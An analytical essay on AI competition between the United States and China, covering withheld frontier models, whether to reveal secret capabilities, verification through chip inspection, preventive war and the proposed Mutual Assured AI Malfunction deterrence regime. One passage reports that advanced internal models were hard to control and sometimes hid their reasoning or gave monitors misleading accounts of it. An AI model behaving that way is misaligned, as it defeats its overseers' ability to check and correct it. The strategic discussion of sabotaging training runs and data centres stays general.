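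Spies can fill some of the gaps. Delaney expects China to follow technical developments inside American AI projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to stop it. But Beijing might have accurate reports and still draw the wrong conclusion, because many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. The CIA made a similar mistake before 1949. Its agents had detailed information about the production in Soviet-occupied Germany of a metal needed to refine uranium, but the analysts who wrote the estimates did not consider it.

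### Models that nobody outside has tested

In November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than any they have released. The report draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

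Published mathematics supports the claim that stronger, unreleased models exist. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An unreleased research version of Claude later produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders learned of both models through these proofs and could not test either model.

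An unreleased model is not always a large advance. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company called it a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

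The real gap between two developers is the gap between their public models, plus the leader's unreleased progress, minus the rival's. Suppose the leader's public model is three months ahead. If its internal model is five months better than its public one, and the rival's internal model is only one month better, the real gap is seven months. If instead the leader's internal model is one month better and the rival's is five, the rival is a month ahead. Most of the evidence about withheld models comes from American companies. Chinese developers probably have less unreleased progress because they are short of chips, but few people outside China can know.

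Developers may not fully understand their own models either. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading account of it. A government planning to use such a model against a rival would have to worry about the model's actual abilities as well as the rival's progress.

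### Whether to reveal a hidden capability

Even a leader that understands its advantage has to decide whether to tell anyone. Unlike tanks, some military capabilities, such as those that exploit software flaws, can stop working once the opponent knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these capabilities clandestine.

A capability that stays secret cannot deter or coerce anyone, and an opponent may not believe a leader that only claims to have one. Demonstrating the capability gives the opponent a chance to counter it. In the 1960s the United States kept quiet about how well it could track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the tracking ability they had lost.

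Green and Long (2020) identify two conditions that make a state more likely to reveal a secret capability: it could replace the capability if it were lost, and it doubts that the opponent will respond effectively. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in a long peacetime rivalry, impressing an opponent can be worth some loss of military effect, whereas most earlier scholars had seen little reason to reveal secret capabilities. It finds support for this argument in the history of Cold War submarine hunting.

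Two cases from the 1980s illustrate the difference. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those controlling nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had a strong reason to keep the programme secret. But when Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to prove that the Soviet government was lying. The administration had other ways of listening and could expect the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

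By this reasoning, a leader should hide a stock of software flaws found by AI. It could more safely reveal an AI-designed sensor that a rival could defeat only by rebuilding its submarines. It could demonstrate a model's general strength even more easily, for example by publishing the model's proof of a famous conjecture. Anyone can check such a proof, which contains nothing that a rival could use as a countermeasure and does not show how the developer trained the model. But the proof is little evidence of whether the model could sink a fleet, and every competitor learns from it that such a model is possible.

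That last effect is a version of the problem that *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) raises in a published exchange with Green and Long. Revealing a capability can help the technology spread, even if nobody finds a countermeasure. In AI, diffusion may be the larger risk, because rivals have often caught up within months.

A state can also reveal part of a secret, and Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* disclosing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Moscow learn that they worked while feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had an effective counter. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can lead an opponent to waste money defending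 against something it only half understands.

Demonstrations can also make a side look stronger than it is. Holmes writes that Soviet warships looked formidable with their missiles and guns on deck, while better American ships hid theirs inside the hull. Jensen finds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that states sometimes reveal secret capabilities in a crisis to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A rival that sees a startling AI demonstration therefore cannot be sure that the side giving it is strong.

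Secrecy also causes problems inside the leader's own government. Few American officials know about all of the country's secret programmes, and players in war games sometimes have to trust that a hidden capability exists and will work. One participant told Green and Long that this amounted to "magic pixie dust". Holmes warns that a weapon may also perform badly if its users have never practised with it. An AI lead adds another layer of secrecy, since the best model may be inside a company that has not told the government everything about it.

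### How sure the leader has to be

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a leader gains *G* if it acts while it alone has a capability, and loses *H* if the rival has secretly matched it and can answer in kind. If *q* is the chance that the rival has matched it, acting is worth on average

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qH*

This is positive only while

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *H*)

If *H* is ten times *G*, the limit is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the leader must be at least 91 per cent sure that it is still alone.

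How long the leader can be that sure depends on what it knows about the rival. Suppose it thinks the rival has an even chance of succeeding within six months, and the same chance of succeeding in each month if it has not already done so. After *t* months, the probability that the rival has succeeded is *q* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/6), which passes the limit in about 25 days. The table shows how better information lengthens this period.

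| What the leader knows | Time until the risk passes 9% |
|---|---|
| Even chance of a match within six months | 25 days |
| The same, but no match is possible in the first four months | 4.3 months |
| No match is possible for four months, then an even chance within the next six | 4.8 months |
| Even chance within six months, and spies with a 50% chance of noticing a match have reported nothing | 48 days |
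| The same, with spies who have an 80% chance of noticing | 3.5 months |

The first two rows have the same median, six months, and differ only in the leader's knowledge of the earliest possible date. That knowledge makes the usable period about five times as long. Spies help because a lack of reports from them is evidence that the rival has not caught up. If they had an 80 per cent chance of noticing a match and have reported none, the odds that the rival has caught up are a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

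The network tool in the earlier example took one month to build and had a window of five and a half months, but that assumed the leader knew the replication lag. A leader with only the information in the first row would have lost the confidence it needed by the time the tool was ready.

The acceptable risk also depends on the size of the possible loss. If *H* were equal to *G*, the leader could accept a 50 per cent risk and wait the full six months. If *H* were a hundred times *G*, the limit would be about 1 per cent, and the leader would pass it in under three days. The formula leaves out retaliation by other means, such as nuclear weapons, which a rival may have even if it has not matched the model.

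Estimates of the earliest date a rival could catch up can easily be wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would need at least six months to match Mythos Preview, but OpenAI reportedly needed only about two. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) says OpenAI and other large companies were already working on similar models when Anthropic made the forecast. A government that had treated six months as a safe minimum would have been wrong by about four months, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same country and have many of the same investors, suppliers and former colleagues.

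### Restraint and worst-case planning

A leader that needs to be 91 per cent sure before acting will often not act. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty will last because each side is unsure what AI will be able to do, what the other has already developed or stolen, and how much the other knows about it. Even a government's own analysts cannot evaluate every classified claim their colleagues make. The essay treats this uncertainty as a reason for cooperation and warns that the danger could rise if one side became confident of winning.

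The same uncertainty can push a country that fears attack to act. If it stands to lose 100 from a hidden enemy capability and can protect itself completely for 1, it should do so once it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the capability exists. The leader may therefore be far too unsure to attack while its rival is worried enough to build more missiles, disperse its forces or speed up its own AI programme. The leader then sees these preparations without being certain of the reason for them. The Modern War Institute expects that constant uncertainty in the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but also weaken the incentive to strike first.

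American intelligence after the first Soviet nuclear test shows how quickly estimates of a rival's capability can swing. In October 1949, weeks after the CIA's mistaken forecast, Air Force intelligence reported that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951. Soviet leaders had wanted to keep the test secret so that Washington would not speed up its own nuclear work. The test's discovery helped prompt NSC 68, which called for massive military spending.

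Pruet and colleagues observe that poor information can make governments complacent or fearful, and may also tempt them to attack first. But better information may also lead a government to take more risks if it becomes sure it would win.

### What verification could reveal

Verification could reduce some of this uncertainty by letting one country check another's claims about its AI programme. Delaney thinks the great powers would need verification for any lasting arrangement to restrain their AI development, since each would otherwise be under pressure to break out before the others did.

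Chips are the most promising target for inspection. Inspectors could count them at declared data centres, compare the total with sales records and measure the electricity they use. They could also require each chip to keep a record of its work, then re-run small parts of a training run to verify the record. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for undeclared work, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those used. The check works only if inspectors know where all the chips are and can recognise undeclared work. A country might hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building, but the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model would be much harder to conceal.

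Governments could use such data to work out the measures that Pruet and colleagues propose, including how much AI output a country can sustain at a given quality and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency. Both measure what a country could do with its chips, and the country might have found a way to do much more with them than its rivals assume.

Verifying how anyone uses a finished model would be much harder. Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a secret military project could run several copies in one room. Inspectors could test the models that a developer declared, but they would face the same problem as Anthropic, whose own tests no longer register improvement. Chip inspections also would not reveal that a researcher had found a better algorithm.

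Developers will also resist giving inspectors information that competitors could use. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes structured transparency, in which agreed tests confirm what a system can and cannot do without exposing how it works. According to the essay, advances in AI should help, first by producing software that both sides can prove to be secure, but neither side can rely on that software until it exists. Delaney lists a cruder option for people who want rival powers to be able to stop one another's projects, which is for AI companies to forgo the very highest level of cybersecurity. Foreign governments could then see more of what the companies were doing, but they could also steal the models.

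The country that is behind has a further reason to refuse inspections, because honest ones could prove how far behind it is. In the example above, proof that the rival could not match the leader for four months extended the leader's window from 25 days to more than four months. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1955, when it rejected Eisenhower's Open Skies plan for the two countries to fly over each other's territory. Secrecy helped it hide how few long-range weapons it had, but also let Americans imagine a large Soviet lead in missiles. Satellite photographs largely ended that fear in 1961, and Washington then publicly announced its superiority. That announcement may have been one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. A country that is behind in AI would probably want inspections to cover the leader's unreleased models as well, which the leading companies have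 most reason to protect.

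## Whether rivals would act before a lead is complete

A state that expects to fall far behind in AI can steal the leader's model, sabotage its data centres or threaten war while it still has the means. The United States debated preventive war in the early 1950s and decided against it, but it held the nuclear lead. A state trailing in AI might be more desperate, because it would expect its position to keep getting worse.

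### The commitment problem

A state starts a preventive war to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why two states may fight one even though a deal would leave both better off. A state that is about to become dominant would like to avoid war by promising its opponent a fair share of what they are disputing. But once it is dominant, it will have a reason to break the promise, and nobody can force it to keep its word. The opponent foresees this and fights while it can still secure something. Powell's condition for war is that the declining state can secure more by fighting now than the rising state can credibly offer it. This happens when the shift in power is large and rapid and war is not too destructive.

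Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If the rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning all 100 and loses 20 from the war either way, so fighting is worth 30 on average. If it waits a year, the leader can keep everything from then on. The most the leader can credibly offer is the whole first year's benefit, worth 10, so the rival fights. An even split would have given each side 50. The table shows how the choice depends on what the rival expects.

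| What the rival expects | Most it can count on by waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| The leader will dictate everything after a year | 10 | 30 |
| The same, but a war now would cost the rival 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Its chance of winning a war will fall only to 45% after a year | 30.5 | 30 |
| Its nuclear forces will survive and secure it 30% of later benefits | 37 | 30 |

A rival that trusts its nuclear forces to survive therefore has much less reason to attack. Even a rival that expects to lose everything may hold back if the war would be terrible enough. Sabotage is tempting because it might stop the shift in power with much less harm than a war.

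Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that gives them up will be weaker in the next negotiation.

A leader could try to make its promise more believable. Delaney suggests that the United States might give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require it to block attempts to build another AI without this rule. The United States may not want to accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the rule was in the model and would stay there.

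### Attacking on poor information

In *Known Unknowns* (summarised in Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military. If rivals could see that decision perfectly, the state would expect them to attack and would not invest, so there would be no war. But if the state might be able to hide the investment, it may invest in secret, and its rivals, knowing this, may attack without clear evidence. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

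AI fits this account well, because a government can see a rival's data centres but not what the rival is training in them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project to gain dominance, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the project existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only about 31 per cent. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be wrong and would still miss a fifth of the real projects.

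Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that standard models of the commitment problem predict too much war because they assume that states know how power will shift. States actually have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. A Chinese government that had trailed by about seven months for years might expect the gap to stay the same and see no need to attack. That judgment would be wrong if automated research then made a seven-month lead worth far more.

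### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will respond to this problem by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each great power threatens to disable any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence under one state's control, which deters all of them from openly seeking dominance.

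The paper distinguishes two kinds of dominance. Subnuclear dominance would let a state win conflicts below the nuclear level, for instance with better drones and cyber weapons, while its opponent kept a working nuclear deterrent. A strategic monopoly would overcome the deterrent too. In the example above, a rival that waits could still count on 37 under subnuclear dominance, but only 10 under a strategic monopoly. The rival should therefore take much larger risks to prevent a strategic monopoly, if it can tell which of the two is coming.

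The threatened attacks would escalate, starting with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model performs badly. A state could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. Delaney adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics.

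*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It compares MAIM more to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur acts to stop a project without waiting for an attack and need not admit responsibility. It adds that rivals might also sabotage a project for fear that its developer could lose control of a superintelligence and endanger everyone, including the developer's own allies.

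According to the paper, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts its advice, which is to make threats of sabotage more orderly. Under that advice, states would explain in advance what they would do at each stage, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and allow some inspection. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals panicked.

### Whether there is a clear trigger

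The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, finds in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence. These include a clear red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it.

The red line is especially hard to set because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* of "salami slicing", in which a leader advances in steps too small to justify an attack. If the leader added 10 per cent to its computing power every month, no single increase would look alarming, but after a year it would have more than three times as much.

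Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems carrying out AI research entirely on their own. Even this may have no obvious starting point. Google's staff have been handing a slowly growing share of code changes to AI agents, and it is hard to say what share would justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russian aircraft would probably enter NATO airspace more often if Russia knew NATO would never shoot one down. These examples show that a vague threat can discourage extreme behaviour. They are less helpful for AI, because the leader would be doing what it regards as normal business, and slightly more of it each month.

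### Whether sabotage would buy enough time

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if that is right, a saboteur could interrupt one large training run by hitting a few sites, though crippling a whole industry would require hitting a great many. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

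The models, the algorithms and most of the researchers would also survive an attack on the data centres. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that lost half its chips and replaced none would regain its former effective computing power in about seven and a half months, and one that lost 90 per cent would need about 25 months. Recovery would probably take longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

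A modest delay might still be enough for a close rival. If China were seven months behind and delayed American development by six, it would be only a month behind, provided its own work continued undisturbed. Russia, which has no comparable AI industry, would only gain time from such a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

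Sabotage may also get harder with repetition. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the victim improves its defences after each attack, so the same method may not work again. More fundamentally, they say, rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before it is finished. If a rival needs four months to confirm what is happening and three to prepare an attack, it can stop a project that takes a year but not one that takes six months. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

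### Whether the threat would be believed

States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes many times. The Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear project, and the United States and Israel damaged Iran's centrifuges. But neither Germany nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power, and the American government might not believe that China would risk it.

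The American threat of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack makes sabotage harder for China. Hendrycks and Khoja use that threat to show that vague warnings work, but here it would deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

The threat might also fail to deter a leader that believed it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of working, a state that races still has a 40 per cent chance of winning, while one that stops has none. To deter a state from racing, the attacker has to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the leader would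 have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods. That is a reasonable defence, but it claims less than the original paper, which argues that the threat would stop states from trying at all.

### Whether it could start a war

Even limited sabotage could lead to a war that neither side wants. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces, so the victim of an attack might see it as much more serious than the attacker intended. If AI made computer networks very secure, states would lose their milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that deterrence would then depend entirely on missiles. A government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was training there.

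Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence itself, and that states would be more likely to misjudge each other without agreed limits and some inspection. Their answer is convincing on inspection and communication, which would help under almost any policy, but less so on leaving data centres exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. A rival that expects an attack to fail has less reason to try one, but it may choose a heavier weapon if it still feels threatened.

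Delaney divides the prediction into three parts. Heproposes a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and lowering all three by ten points gives 15 per cent, while raising them by ten gives 39 per cent.

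Karl Mueller of RAND doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that human-level AI will not end nuclear deterrence, so states have less reason to take extreme measures against a rival that gets it first. If Fearon is right, a preventive attack would be a mistake, but a frightened government could still launch one.

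### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other states know this, which would give those states strong reason to steal the American project or attack it. The United States would gain little from racing if rivals could keep up by spying, and security good enough to stop the spying would give them a stronger reason to attack.

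They see only three ways out, and reject each of them:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- The project might stay secret, but its size makes this unlikely.
- Rivals might hold back because they expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

They add that a fast race makes the developer more likely to lose control of its AI. Even a successful American project could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

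The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. Spies might steal enough to keep China close but not level, and fear of nuclear war might prevent an attack even if the spies stole nothing. Secrecy may also be easier than Katzke and Futerman suggest, since satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show the quality of the model inside it.

They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But this depends on the low value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, the state would need a better than even chance that the other will hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, racing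 would always be better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the racers' own view of the payoffs and revise it in two steps.

| Outcome for one state | Racers' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

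In the final column, racing is as good as holding back if the other side holds back, and better if the other side races. The case for restraint therefore depends on a further claim, that a state which races makes its opponent more likely to race. If the opponent has an 80 per cent chance of racing when the state races and a 30 per cent chance when it holds back, racing is worth 1.4 on average and holding back is worth 2.1.

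Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that there was no real race, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. By late 2026 this was only partly true. Chinese companies were still publishing strong models, but the US government was restricting their access to computing power abroad and accusing them of copying American models on an industrial scale.

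The racers' answer is that restraint by one side leaves the lead to the other. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that not building it leaves a 20 per cent chance that China will, with results just as bad for America. A self-interested government would then build it. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the chance that China builds it falls below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to achieve this, even if the inspections are far from perfect. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A government that does not believe in those dangers, or thinks that only careless rivals face them, would still have reason to race.

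### How fast replication cuts both ways

Because rivals can easily copy AI models, they have less reason to launch a preventive attack. If China can match an American model within months, it does not face the permanent loss of power that makes the commitment problem dangerous. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, obtain the results by spying and then put them to better use. An attack would damage the research China hoped to copy. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Theft is also much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

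This calming effect lasts only while China can copy American models and a short lag means a small gap in capability. If American companies made their models impossible to steal, China would lose its safest way of keeping up. If automated research sped up progress, the same seven-month lag would mean a much larger gap, and China would have less time to react. If a rival took four months to decide whether to act, the leader's capability would grow by about a quarter in that time if it were doubling every year, but would quadruple if it were doubling every two months.

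Fast replication also puts pressure on the leader. A government that expects to lose its advantage in seven months has to decide quickly whether to use it, and may consider sabotaging its rival's data centres to prolong it. Mueller includes this among the possible causes of a preventive attack, so the leader could attack first.
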